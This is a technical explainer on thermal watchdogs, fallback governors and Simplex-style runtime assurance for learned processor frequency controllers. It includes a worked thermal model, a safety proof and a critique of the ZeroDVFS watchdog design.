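# Hardware watchdogs for learned controllers: thermal cut-offs, fallback governors and re-enable conditions

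## What does a learned controller do to a chip's temperature, and what is a watchdog?

A learned controller is a trained program that sets how fast a processor runs and therefore how much heat it produces. It can save time and energy, but it can also be badly wrong, and a chip that runs too hot slows down, ages early or fails. Here, a hardware watchdog is an independent monitor that overrides the learned controller when the processor's temperature crosses a limit, and hands control to a simpler one.

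### Clock speed, voltage and heat

Most modern processors can run at several combinations of clock frequency and supply voltage. A higher combination executes more instructions per second but draws more power, and a chip may be physically unable to hold the highest one for long (Wysocki, 2017, *CPU Performance Scaling*, Linux kernel documentation). Changing the combination while the chip runs is called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS).

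A chip's power rises steeply with its clock speed. Each tick of the clock charges and discharges tiny capacitances in the circuit, using energy proportional to the square of the voltage V. At a frequency of f ticks per second, power P is therefore proportional to V²f. A faster clock also needs a higher voltage, roughly in proportion to f, so P ∝ f³. *PELM* (Yang and Xia, 2026) uses this relation to motivate its controller. Cutting the frequency by 20% reduces power to 0.8³, or about 51%, of its original value. The job takes 25% longer but uses 64% of the energy. The cubic relation is a rule of thumb, since some power leaks away whether or not the clock ticks, and the voltage cannot fall indefinitely.

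In Linux, a governor picks the frequency. The *performance* governor requests the highest frequency that the current settings allow, and *powersave* the lowest; neither takes the workload into account. *Ondemand* measures the fraction of time in which the processor was busy and sets the frequency in proportion, going straight to the maximum once the load passes a threshold. *Schedutil* gets its estimate of load from the kernel's task scheduler and computes

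f = 1.25 × f₀ × util / max

Here util is the estimated load, max is the largest value that estimate can take, and f₀ is the chip's top frequency (or its current frequency, if the load estimate does not already correct for clock speed). The chip runs at half its top speed at 40% load and at full speed at 80%. Some drivers, such as Intel's intel_pstate, bypass these governors and apply their own rules.

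None of the four rules takes temperature as an input. Linux handles heat separately, with thermal governors. *Power allocator governor tunables*, in the Linux kernel documentation, covers one of these, a feedback controller that uses a figure for the power a device can sustain.

### Why researchers train controllers for this

Simple rules leave much performance unused. *Dissecting the Impact of Mobile DVFS Governors on LLM Inference Performance* (Zhang, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compared the default governors on Google Pixel phones running language models with all 2,808 fixed combinations of processor, graphics and memory frequency. The best fixed combination produced the first piece of text up to 40.4% sooner using the same energy.

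The cause was a lack of coordination. The main processor spends much of its time waiting for the graphics chip, so its load appears low and its governor lowers the clock. The graphics chip then waits longer for instructions, its own load drops, and its governor lowers that clock too. Zhang and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". Their remedy was to measure good combinations in advance and look them up at run time, which involves no learning. But the table covers only the workloads and conditions that someone measured, and the number of combinations grows fast.

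Reinforcement learning is an alternative. A program tries settings, receives a numerical score (the reward) for the results, and adjusts its choices to increase that score. Designers who care about heat include a penalty for it in the reward. Yang and Xia did this in PELM, a controller that sets frequencies every 100 ms, along with how much of a language model to run for each piece of text. They tested it on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for embedded use, and ended any session that reached 78 °C. The penalty helped. Methods that ignored temperature, including the built-in governors, finished as few as 19% of the queries under the heaviest workload, while PELM and an older learned governor, zTT, finished every query in all conditions but one.

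The exception was the largest model with the fan at its lowest setting, where PELM completed 45% of the queries and zTT completed 34% before the temperature reached 78 °C. PELM could have slowed the graphics clock further, since it averaged 48% of its maximum in those runs and the board allows it to drop to about 23%. Heat was one of several terms in the reward, which also included speed.

*ZeroDVFS* (Pivezhandi, Banisharif and colleagues, January 2026) describes a more ambitious controller, meant to work on a board where it has never run. It splits the decision between two cooperating agents. The profiler agent picks the number of processor cores and their frequency, and is rewarded for finishing work quickly and using little energy. The other agent ranks the cores by temperature so that work does not pile up on the hot ones. On the main test board, a Jetson TX2 with six cores and twelve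 frequency levels, this split reduces about two billion possible actions to 54.

The agents train partly on synthetic experience from a learned model of the board, and a large language model reads each new program's source code to estimate how the program will behave. This estimate takes seconds, whereas measuring the program at every setting takes 8 to 12 hours. The size of the energy saving is unclear. The headline figure is 7.09 times better efficiency, but the paper gives the point of comparison as *ondemand* in some places and as a table-based scheduler called Precise in others. Its own results for Precise (75.5 mJ against 9.1 mJ) give a factor of 8.3.

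Decision time and prediction error bear more directly on heat. The Python version that Pivezhandi and colleagues tested takes 358 ms to make a decision, so they recommend it only for tasks that last a second or more. Its predictions are also less accurate on unfamiliar hardware. Predicted running times are off by an average of 10.9% on the TX2, but without retraining the error rises to 64.5% on a Jetson Orin NX and 73.2% on a RubikPi, a board with a Qualcomm chip. These errors can't be converted into degrees, but they leave little reason to trust the model's temperature predictions, so the design includes a thermal watchdog and, at first, caps on frequency.

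The reward does not supply a limit either. Each core at or below 50 °C scores 50 minus its temperature, and each core above 50 °C scores −1, whether it is at 51 °C or 95 °C. The agent's score is the average over the cores, so it can be higher when one core is dangerously hot. Five cores at 40 °C and one at 95 °C average about 8.2, while six cores at 45 °C average only 5. Such a wide spread is unlikely in practice because cores on one chip share their heat. PELM's penalty also flattens out. Apart from a term for how fast the temperature is changing, it follows an S-shaped curve that is 99% of the way to its maximum at 78 °C.

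### The simplest thermal model

How hot a chip gets depends on the power going in and on how easily heat gets out. The simplest useful model treats the whole chip as one lump of material at a single temperature:

C dT/dt = P − (T − Ta)/R

T is the junction temperature, which is the temperature of the silicon. Ta is the temperature of the surrounding (ambient) air. P is the electrical power in watts, nearly all of which becomes heat. R is the thermal resistance in °C per watt, the number of degrees above the air temperature the chip must be to shed one watt. A better heat sink or a faster fan lowers R. C is the heat capacity in joules per °C, the energy needed to warm the lump by one degree. The left side is the rate at which heat accumulates, and the right side is heat in minus heat out.

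At constant power the temperature stops changing when the two sides of that balance cancel, which happens at

T∞ = Ta + R × P

On the way there, the gap to T∞ shrinks exponentially. From a starting temperature T₀,

T(t) = T∞ + (T₀ − T∞) e^(−t/τ), with τ = R × C

The time constant τ is the time in which the chip covers about 63% of the remaining distance.

It helps to have definite numbers. The ones in this table are invented for illustration and describe no real board.

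| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Ambient temperature, Ta | 25 °C |
| Thermal resistance, R | 5 °C/W |
| Heat capacity, C | 4 J/°C |
| Time constant, τ = R × C | 20 s |
| Highest power under the learned controller | 15 W |
| Power under the fallback controller | 3 W |
| Settling temperature at 15 W | 25 + 5 × 15 = 100 °C |
| Settling temperature at 3 W | 25 + 5 × 3 = 40 °C |

The fallback controller is a simple controller that takes over from the learned one. The 15 W is the most the chip can draw under any setting the learned controller might pick. If the cube law held exactly, cutting power from 15 W to 3 W would slow the chip to about 58% of full speed. Leakage makes the real slowdown larger, but a fallback need not make the machine extremely slow.

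If the learned controller switches a chip at 40 °C to the worst setting, the temperature passes 60 °C after about 8 seconds, 80 °C after 22 and 95 °C after 50. The chip heats fastest at the start, when it is furthest below its settling temperature. It initially warms by 3 °C per second, so it gains about one degree in the 358 ms that ZeroDVFS needs for one decision. A monitor that checks the temperature several times a second therefore has time to act.

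Real chips follow this equation surprisingly well. Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, ran an image-recognition model nonstop on a laptop with an Apple M5 chip and fitted the one-lump model to the measured temperatures. The typical error was under 1 °C. The fitted time constant was 20 seconds and the resistance 2.8 °C/W, and the chip settled at 95.6 °C. So the invented time constant is realistic, and the invented resistance suits a device with weaker cooling than a fan-cooled laptop. With a much lighter image-recognition model, the fit gave 45 seconds and 3.3 °C/W, most likely because the fans ran slower. R and C describe a chip and its cooling under particular conditions, so their values change with those conditions.

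The model also leaves out the separate parts that heat passes through and the effect of temperature on leakage power. *HeatCache* (2026), which deals with liquid-cooled graphics processors, applies the same balance separately to the silicon, package, coolant and radiator, with each passing heat to the next and the radiator passing it to the room. Because the silicon is small, its temperature can jump well before the parts around it respond, and a model that treats them all as a single lump smooths out that jump. *Thermal Modeling and Optimal Allocation of Avionics Safety-critical Tasks on Heterogeneous MPSoCs* (2025) relies on the same straight-line relation between power and settling temperature, and notes that it ignores leakage power, which depends on temperature. A hot chip leaks more current, draws more power and gets hotter still, so the 15 W above has to be read as the worst case with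 the chip already hot.

### Two kinds of watchdog

Embedded engineers have used the word "watchdog" for decades, but they usually mean a watchdog timer, which is a counter that runs down towards zero. Working software restarts the counter at regular intervals, typically between ten milliseconds and a minute or more. If the software crashes or gets stuck, the counter reaches zero and the timer resets the computer or switches its outputs to a safe state. This is useful in a space probe or a factory robot, where nobody is on hand to reset the computer.

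A watchdog timer detects that software has failed to restart it in time. A limit monitor detects that a measured quantity has crossed a threshold, which here means that the temperature is too high. It needs a sensor, a set threshold, and a way to take over control. From here on, "watchdog" alone means a limit monitor, and the timer is always called a "watchdog timer". A system can have both, and some designs combine them by letting the software restart the timer only after passing a set of health checks, which may include one for overheating.

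The difference matters because a learned controller can fail while still producing decisions on time. A typical neural network performs the same arithmetic whatever its output, so a disastrous frequency takes no longer to compute than a sensible one. Suppose ZeroDVFS's loop runs on the illustrative chip and restarts a watchdog timer after each decision. Every 358 ms it produces a valid frequency that the hardware accepts. The program has not crashed or missed a deadline, so the timer never runs out, even though the chip settles at 100 °C.

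This could happen for several ordinary reasons. The controller may be on a board unlike the one it trained on. Its reward may have weighted speed so heavily that a small gain outweighed a lot of extra heat. Or the surroundings may have changed, even if the controller is as good as ever. If the air around the illustrative chip warms from 25 °C to 45 °C, the same 15 W brings the chip to 120 °C.

That last kind of failure does not require learning. In simulations of a robot in desert heat, Roy and colleagues limited how often the robot could use its largest vision model, and tuned this fixed limit so that the chip never overheated at 45 °C. With the same limit, the chip was throttled (its clock was slowed because of heat) for 16% of the mission at 50 °C and 31% at 55 °C. Controllers that measured only how long each answer took also let the chip overheat above 40 °C, because answers slow down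 only after throttling has begun, whereas a thermometer measures temperature directly.

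## How can a temperature limit hold whatever the learned controller predicts?

If five conditions hold, a temperature watchdog keeps the chip from exceeding its limit, however wrong the learned controller is about heat.

### The proof

Let L be the temperature the chip must not exceed, and let θ be the trip temperature, the reading at which the watchdog acts. The conditions are:

1. The sensor's reading is never more than e degrees away from the temperature of the hottest point on the chip.
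2. No action open to the learned controller warms the chip faster than r degrees per second.
3. The watchdog takes a reading at least every Δ seconds. After a reading of θ or more, the fallback controller is in charge within a further a seconds, and nothing the learned controller does can prevent this.
4. The fallback controller cools the chip from every temperature at which it can take over, and never lets it get hotter than it was at the takeover.
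5. The learned controller gets control, at the start or after a trip, only when the latest reading is below θ.

The designer then chooses θ low enough that

θ + e + r(Δ + a) ≤ L

Suppose the learned controller is in charge and the latest reading was below θ, so the true temperature at that moment was below θ + e. The next reading comes within Δ seconds. If it is also below θ, the same bound holds from that reading. If it is θ or more, the fallback takes over within another a seconds. The learned controller therefore never runs for more than Δ + a seconds after the latest reading below θ, and in that time the chip warms by at most r(Δ + a). Its temperature stays at or below L until the takeover, and the fallback prevents it from rising after that. When the learned controller regains control, the reading is below θ, so the same argument applies again. By induction, the chip never exceeds L.

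The learned controller affects this argument only through r, the fastest warming that any permitted action can cause. r depends on the chip's power and heat capacity, not on the controller's forecast. A controller that expects 60 °C when the chip is heading for 100 °C will trip the watchdog sooner or more often than an accurate one, but the same inequality applies to both controllers.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) prove a general version in *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots. Their monitor runs at fixed intervals and switches to a safe controller if any sequence of actions could take the robot out of its safe region within two intervals. One interval covers the wait until the next check and the other covers the wait until the safe controller's next turn, much like Δ and a above. They don't need to prove anything about how the untrusted controller chooses its actions, but they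 do need the complete set of actions it could output, and the theorem fails if the controller can act outside that set. For a chip, the set usually consists of the frequencies and core counts that the hardware accepts. If the learned controller can also slow the fan, the fallback may not cool the chip unless it speeds the fan up again.

This conclusion depends on the conditions being met. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) warn in their tutorial on guards of this kind, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that real systems deviate from their models, and that a large enough deviation invalidates any guarantee derived from the model.

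### The Simplex architecture

Engineers were using this arrangement well before the current wave of learned controllers. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) date the Simplex architecture to about twenty years earlier. The usual reference is Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha questioned the common belief that diversity in software makes a system robust, and proposed backing up a complex component with a simple, reliable one instead.

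Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller runs the system in normal conditions, and nobody has to prove it safe. The baseline controller is simple enough to prove safe, though it usually performs worse. The decision module monitors the system and switches to the baseline controller when the system is close to an unsafe state. On a chip, these are the learned controller, the fallback controller and the watchdog.

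Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast one if the system lets it only rearrange the items, without adding, changing or deleting any. A checker then makes one pass through the result to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns a timer, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that this would hold even if the "fast program" were a person sorting by hand.

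Checking a control command is harder than checking that a list is sorted, because there is often no way to tell whether a single command to an aircraft is the correct one. In Sha's solution, the system rejects a command that might take the aircraft beyond the states the simple controller can stabilise, and gives any other command "the benefit of doubt". A poor command can therefore get through, as long as the simple controller could still recover from its effects.

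Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

The simple side must be protected from corruption by faults in the complex software, run on time, and work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. In the temperature proof, the conditions on override, delay and cooling represent these requirements. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), a paper on recovering from faults by restarting the computer, notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The guarantee no longer holds if the decision module or the baseline controller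 does not execute correctly.

### From a recoverable region to a switching rule

A system can still be within its limits when it is too late to stop it from exceeding them. Simplex designs therefore use a stricter set of states, the recoverable region, from which the fallback controller can take over and keep the system within its limits from then on. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, puts no time limit on this requirement, because in general nobody can know in advance how long the fallback will need to overcome the system's momentum.

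The forward switching condition is the test that triggers the handover. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, define it for a system that checks its state at regular intervals. The test must come out true if the proposed action could do either of two things:

- bring the system into an unsafe state before the next check;
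- leave it in an unrecoverable state at the next check.

The test may also be true at other times, since an overcautious test is still valid and only reduces performance. A system that starts in a recoverable state then stays safe, by the same kind of induction as before, because the next state will be recoverable if the test is false, and the fallback takes over while the current state is still recoverable if the test is true.

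A maximum rate of change is enough to construct such a test. Suppose that every value of some quantity x up to b is recoverable, that x cannot rise faster than r per second, and that checks come every η seconds, with the handover taking effect at once. Between checks x rises by at most rη. If x is below b − rη at one check, it will still be below b at the next. So the forward switching condition can simply be

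x ≥ b − rη

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes this shrinking of the recoverable region as a common technique. The trip temperature comes from the same subtraction, with the handover time added to η and the sensor error also subtracted.

Yang and colleagues use the example of a water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 11. They prove that their baseline controller can recover from any level between 0.0384 and 10.9709. If the level can rise by at most 1 unit per second and is checked every half second, the system has to switch to the baseline controller at about 10.47.

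Designers can make r less pessimistic by using the action the controller has just proposed, as Damare and colleagues and Yang and colleagues do. At 90 °C, the illustrative chip would keep warming at 15 W but would cool by 2 °C per second at 5 W, so a watchdog that read the requested setting could leave the learned controller in charge if that setting was 5 W. A plain temperature cut-off ignores the request, which causes some needless trips but leaves one less input that could be wrong.

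### The recoverable region of a chip

Suppose the illustrative chip has a limit of 95 °C. Under the 3 W fallback, its temperature moves towards 40 °C, whether it starts at 30 °C or 95 °C. It never passes 95 °C in either case, so the recoverable region consists of all temperatures up to the limit.

With one lump and a constant fallback power, every temperature up to the limit is recoverable if the chip settles at or below the limit under fallback power. For this chip, that requires a fallback power of at most 14 W. At any higher power, no temperature is recoverable, because the chip will eventually exceed the limit from any starting point. With leakage, hot silicon may draw so much extra power that above some temperature even the fallback cannot cool it, and the recoverable region then ends at that temperature.

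The rate r is also easy to bound. Heat accumulates fastest when none escapes, so the illustrative chip can't warm faster than P/C = 15/4 = 3.75 °C per second. Near the limit, the actual rate is much lower. At 91 °C the chip warms at 0.45 °C per second, because most of the 15 W is already escaping. But a watchdog that needs half a second to act loses less than 2 °C of operating range by assuming the higher rate. The bound holds as long as the air is no hotter than the chip.

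The surroundings affect the fallback more. At 3 W, the chip exceeds 95 °C if the air is above 80 °C, or if the thermal resistance rises from 5 °C/W to more than about 23 °C/W, perhaps because a heat sink has come loose. Both are large changes, and the fallback can tolerate smaller ones because it draws so little power.

The least trustworthy assumption in this calculation is that the hardware heats up as a single lump. If the silicon alone had a heat capacity of 0.5 J/°C (another invented figure), the bound on its heating rate would be 30 °C per second, and its temperature could rise by up to 15 °C during a half-second delay. The proof still works, but only if r is the bound for the silicon that the limit is supposed to protect.

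### Why most systems are harder

In the one-lump model, the chip starts to cool as soon as the fallback takes over, whereas a car keeps moving after the driver brakes. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, where no controller can prevent the crash even though the car has not hit anything yet.

A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. From 100 miles per hour, braking at 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres. The recoverable region is therefore bounded by a curve on a graph of distance against speed. A watchdog that measured only the distance to the wall would need a threshold of at least 125 metres to protect a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, and it would then also stop a slow car that had plenty of room.

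Heat can behave this way too, depending on where the limit applies. If the limit protects a phone's case instead of its silicon, the case can keep warming after the power drops, because the hotter silicon is still passing heat to it. Whether a state is recoverable then depends on both temperatures.

Sometimes the missing variable is less obvious. Phan and colleagues designed a rover that turns back to the last charging station when its battery falls below a threshold, but the charge it needs depends on the return trip. The threshold is right only if that trip uses no more energy than the outward trip did, and only the baseline version of the steering software guarantees this. So when the route planner switches to its baseline, the steering has to switch as well.

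With several variables, engineers seldom find the exact recoverable region, so they use a smaller one that they can prove safe. One common tool is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always falls while the fallback is running. If the system starts below a certain value of this function, it stays below it, so the states below that value form a safe region. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a mass on a damped spring whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. Their proven region is an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. Some states outside the ellipse are also recoverable, but a watchdog that relies on the ellipse would trip there anyway.

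The stop-sign example from Yang and colleagues has the same drawback. Their car has to stop by position 11.3, but their software could find a proof only when they treated the sign as 1.3 units closer.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) wanted a delivery robot to stay within one metre of its path on a pavement two metres wide. Judging this requires the robot's heading as well as its offset from the path. A robot half a metre off the path may be fine if it is pointing back towards the path, but may not be if it is pointing at the road.

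The same group, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, returned to the problem in October 2026 in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They give two reasons why proven regions for such nonlinear systems come out too small. Lyapunov methods produce symmetrical shapes that may fit the true region badly, and methods that compute every state the system could reach have to round outwards at each step, so the rounding accumulates. The group instead does the heavy computation in advance for many small ranges of conditions, then assembles the applicable region while the robot drives. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, whereas a temperature cut-off needs only one comparison.

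### What the proof leaves open

A watchdog that tripped at start-up and never gave control back would satisfy every condition of the proof. Desai and colleagues add a separate condition that the safe controller always brings the system back to a state where the advanced one can resume, and they point out that their safety theorem does not need it. The timing of the switch back therefore mostly affects performance, provided that it respects the trip threshold. Completing a task on time is a different property from staying within a limit, and Phan and colleagues note that Simplex has not traditionally covered it.

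The proof also doesn't limit the number of trips. A learned controller that always selects 15 W will trip the illustrative chip's watchdog, get control back, and trip it again for as long as the machine is on. Frequent trips can undermine protection if they lead people to disable the watchdog. Hobbs and colleagues describe this worry about Auto GCAS, a system that automatically pulls F-16 fighters out of a dive towards the ground. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

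The bound applies only to the temperature that the sensor measures, within the sensor's error. A battery or a memory chip on the same board can overheat while the processor stays cool. The fallback can also break a limit that nobody is monitoring, such as a deadline. If a calculation takes 20 milliseconds at full clock speed, it takes about 34 at 58% of that speed. A motor that needs a new command every 30 milliseconds would then get each one late, even with the processor at a safe 40 °C.

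## What makes a watchdog independent of the software it guards?

The temperature proof assumes that the watchdog reads the temperature on time and takes control regardless of what the learned controller does. That is realistic only if the watchdog keeps working when the learned controller fails, which depends partly on what they share. They may share a processor, an operating system, a temperature sensor and an actuator (on a chip, the circuit that sets the clock or supplies the power).

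A watchdog that shares all four can still protect a chip from a bad forecast, because a bad forecast doesn't damage any of them. Protection against crashes, hangs and faulty hardware requires more separation.

### Four places to put a watchdog

| Where the watchdog runs | What it shares with the learned controller | What it survives | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-space process | Processor, kernel, sensor, actuator | Bad decisions, and usually a crash of the learned controller | Another program killing it or taking its processor time; a kernel crash |
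| Kernel's thermal framework | Processor, kernel, sensor, actuator | The above, and the death of any user-space process | A kernel crash or hang |
| Firmware on a separate microcontroller | Often the sensor and actuator | The above, and a kernel crash | A bug in its own firmware; loss of its own power or clock |
| Hard-wired comparator that cuts the power | Sometimes the sensor | Any software failure that leaves its settings alone | A faulty sensor, a wrong threshold or a stuck power switch |

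Ordinary programs run in user space, outside the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and allocates processor time and controls the hardware. In *Thermal Management Active Architecture*, a 2011 planning note for Linux, Jahnke wrote that a user-space process can "die, be killed, or starve". A process starves when other programs take the processor time it needs. Jahnke considered having the kernel restart the thermal program if its regular heartbeat signal stopped, which amounts to a watchdog timer in software. In the final plan, the kernel kept its own default governor as a backup. Because an overheating chip may also make the kernel unstable, Jahnke concluded that the hardware must be able to detect overheating directly and reset the system.

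The kernel's thermal framework can cap the clock frequency without help from any other program, and user-space requests above the cap then have no effect. But if the kernel hangs, the clock can stay at the last setting the learned controller chose, and nothing in Linux will lower it.

A microcontroller is a small computer with its own processor and memory. Most laptops have one that manages the fans and the power button. It keeps running when Linux crashes, but it can protect the laptop during a crash only if it can act without Linux. Firmware that detects 95 °C and sends Linux a request for a lower frequency still depends on Linux. The microcontroller needs its own connection to the clock, the reset line or the power supply. Its firmware can have bugs too, though a short program with one job is easier to check than an operating system.

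A thermal cut-off can use a comparator, a circuit that compares the voltage from a temperature sensor with a fixed reference voltage. Its output flips when the sensor voltage passes the reference, and engineers can wire that output straight to a power switch, so the cut-off works without a program that could crash. But the circuit can't save files or try a lower frequency before cutting power. Designers therefore usually let software act at a lower temperature and keep the hard-wired cut-off in case the software fails.

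### ZeroDVFS's watchdog

ZeroDVFS, the controller meant for unfamiliar boards, has a watchdog in the form of a daemon, a program that runs continuously in the background. Pivezhandi and colleagues give it these rules:

- Read the temperature sensors every 100 ms.
- If any core is above 60 °C, set all cores to their minimum frequency.
- If the temperature is above 65 °C, switch to the *powersave* governor and log a critical event.
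- Return control to the learned controller only after the temperature has dropped below 50 °C.

On the Jetson TX2, the minimum frequency is 345 MHz, about 17% of the maximum. The 65 °C rule switches the governor to *powersave*, which also requests the minimum frequency, so the switch won't cool a chip that is still warming at 345 MHz. It may still be useful if the daemon then stops, because the kernel will keep applying *powersave*.

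Pivezhandi and colleagues call this daemon a "hardware-level watchdog" that provides "guaranteed thermal protection regardless of RL prediction accuracy" (RL is reinforcement learning). They are partly right about accuracy. A wrong prediction alone can't stop the daemon from acting, because it compares a measured temperature with a fixed number and never uses the learned model.

But the watchdog isn't hardware-level. The daemon gets its readings from sysfs, a set of files through which the Linux kernel publishes information about the hardware. Each reading requires a working kernel, a working sensor driver and processor time. The daemon also needs the kernel to slow the cores. The watchdog therefore belongs in the first row of the table, with the least independent designs.

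The daemon may have trouble getting processor time in this setup. Pivezhandi and colleagues ran their experiments at high priority under Linux's FIFO real-time scheduler, which lets a program keep its core until it finishes, has to wait for something, or gives way to a more urgent real-time program. Ordinary programs get whatever time is left, and the paper doesn't give the daemon's priority.

Suppose the daemon is an ordinary program and a real-time workload fills every core. By default, Linux withholds 5% of each second from real-time programs, so the daemon might wait 0.95 seconds to run. On the illustrative chip, which can't warm faster than 3.75 °C per second, that wait adds at most about 3.6 °C. A designer could allow for this, but some real-time systems turn the reserve off, and then the wait has no upper limit.

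The override is also uncertain. Both the daemon and the learned controller set frequencies through the kernel, and Pivezhandi and colleagues describe no lock that would make the kernel refuse the controller's requests after a trip. If a bug made the controller ignore the 50 °C rule, the controller could raise the clock again, and the daemon would lower it at the next reading. The controller decides every 358 ms and the daemon takes a reading every 100 ms, so the controller's setting would be in force for at most 28% of the time. The illustrative chip, which draws 15 W at the controller's setting and 3 W at the daemon's, would still cool below 60 °C.

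A faster controller would reverse this result. Pivezhandi and colleagues expect a C++ version to decide in under 10 ms. The daemon would intervene ten times a second, but this version could undo each intervention almost at once, so its setting would be in force at least 90% of the time. The illustrative chip would then settle at about 94 °C or higher. A lock in the kernel would prevent this however fast the controller was.

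The design has two more protections, and both are also software. On a new board, the system starts with at most half the maximum frequency and half the cores. The frequency cap rises to 65% after 5 samples from the new board and 80% after 10, and disappears after 20. But each step also requires the average prediction error to be below 50%, and on both new boards the reported error after 20 samples is still above 60%. The paper doesn't explain which rule wins. (It reports errors of 15.8% and 22.1% after 50 samples, so the caps would presumably go by then.)

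The other protection checks for uncertain predictions. The system runs its model ten times with parts of the network randomly switched off, and hands the decision to the *ondemand* governor if the results vary too much. At the paper's figure of 122 ms for a single pass, ten runs in sequence would take 1.2 seconds, but the reported decision time is only 358 ms. The timed version probably didn't include the check, unless the runs were much faster or happened in parallel.

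Pivezhandi and colleagues report no trial of the watchdog. In their main energy comparison, the three methods reached 42.1 to 44.0 °C, at least 16 °C below the first trip. They say they discarded runs with thermal throttling, but not what the daemon did during those runs. They also list thermal safety proofs with fail-safe mechanisms as future work, which is hard to reconcile with the word "guaranteed".

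In a simple trial, the researchers could replace the learned controller with a program that always requests the top frequency, let the board pass 60 °C, and record how soon the clock speeds fall. They could then repeat the test with real-time work on every core, and once more after killing the daemon.

### The limits already built into the Jetson TX2

If the daemon failed, the TX2 would still have its own protection. NVIDIA's documentation for the board gives four temperature limits, listed here after the two from ZeroDVFS.

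| Temperature | Action | Carried out by |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | All cores to minimum frequency | ZeroDVFS's daemon |
| 65 °C | Switch to *powersave* | ZeroDVFS's daemon |
| 95.5 °C | Throttling | NVIDIA's software |
| 99.5 °C | Throttling | Hardware |
| 100.5 °C | Shutdown | NVIDIA's software |
| 101 °C | Shutdown | Hardware |

The software is set to act before the hardware for both throttling and shutdown. If Linux is working, throttling at 95.5 °C should normally be enough. If Linux has hung with the clock at a high setting, it doesn't respond at 95.5 °C, and the hardware slows the chip at 99.5 °C. If that also fails, the hardware shuts the chip down at 101 °C.

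A chip warming by 1 °C per second crosses the half-degree between the two shutdown limits in half a second, and Linux usually needs longer than that to close its programs cleanly. In a rise that fast, the hardware would probably shut the chip down before Linux finished, which would protect the chip but lose unsaved work.

These figures don't match the ones in the ZeroDVFS paper. ZeroDVFS sets its watchdog to trip at 60 °C, which it describes as 10 °C below the TX2's throttling threshold of 70 °C. Elsewhere it gives the threshold as 50 °C and builds the temperature agent's reward around that number. If 50 °C were correct, the board would start throttling before the watchdog tripped. Both thresholds are below NVIDIA's lowest limit, 95.5 °C. The experiments may have used a different board configuration, but the paper doesn't mention one.

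The discrepancy errs towards caution, so it mainly reduces speed. With air at 25 °C, the illustrative chip can sustain 14 W at 95 °C but only 7 W at 60 °C. Only NVIDIA's protection is truly hardware-level, and a learned controller on this board benefits from it whether or not its designers add a daemon. Not every product has the same layers, though. According to NVIDIA's *Thermal Management*, a guide to its DriveOS software for vehicles, safety builds don't support hardware-based throttling.

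### How Intel and Texas Instruments protect their chips

Intel's processors have a more gradual form of hardware protection, the Adaptive Thermal Monitor, which Intel (2026) describes in the datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors. When any of the chip's temperature sensors reaches the maximum operating temperature, a control circuit keeps lowering the frequency and voltage until the temperature is back under the limit. The circuit lowers the frequency before the voltage and raises the voltage before the frequency, so the voltage is always high enough for the clock speed.

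If the lowest frequency and voltage don't cool the processor enough, the circuit also switches the clocks on and off, running them for 8 microseconds out of every 32. The processor continues to execute instructions, but much more slowly. A short timer and a small gap between the temperatures that start and stop this mode keep it from switching on and off too often near the limit.

The monitor is always enabled and needs no drivers or other software. Intel sets the maximum temperature at the factory, and users can't change it. Software can set an offset, but the chip subtracts it from the maximum, so a faulty program could only make the protection start earlier and slow the computer needlessly.

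Intel also specifies that, while the monitor is active, the processor defers any software request for a frequency above the monitor's own target until the thermal event is over, but applies requests for a lower one. A learned controller can therefore cool the chip further but can't heat it up again. ZeroDVFS's daemon seems to lack this kind of lock. Pivezhandi and colleagues disabled Intel's p-state and c-state power management on their Core i7 to give the learned controller complete control, but on a chip with an always-enabled monitor, the controller would still lose that control at the temperature limit.

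Intel states that the cooling system, not the monitor, should hold the processor's temperature during normal operation at its rated base power.

Texas Instruments uses a cruder mechanism in its TDA4x and AM6x processors, which Li and Peng describe in *Thermal Management of TDA4x and AM6x*, an application note from October 2025. A module on the chip manages up to eight temperature sensors and is among the first parts to start at power-on. On the AM62A, the module forces a reset if a reading exceeds 123 °C. The normal clocks stop, power drops sharply, and the chip cools within a few seconds. Once the reading is below 105 °C, the chip boots again, with no software involved at any step.

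Stopping the chip's clocks could also stop the module that decides when to restart the chip. During the reset, the module therefore runs on a clock from the temperature sensor, as Li explains in the earlier *Dynamic Temperature Detection and Thermal Management of TDA4x and AM6x*.

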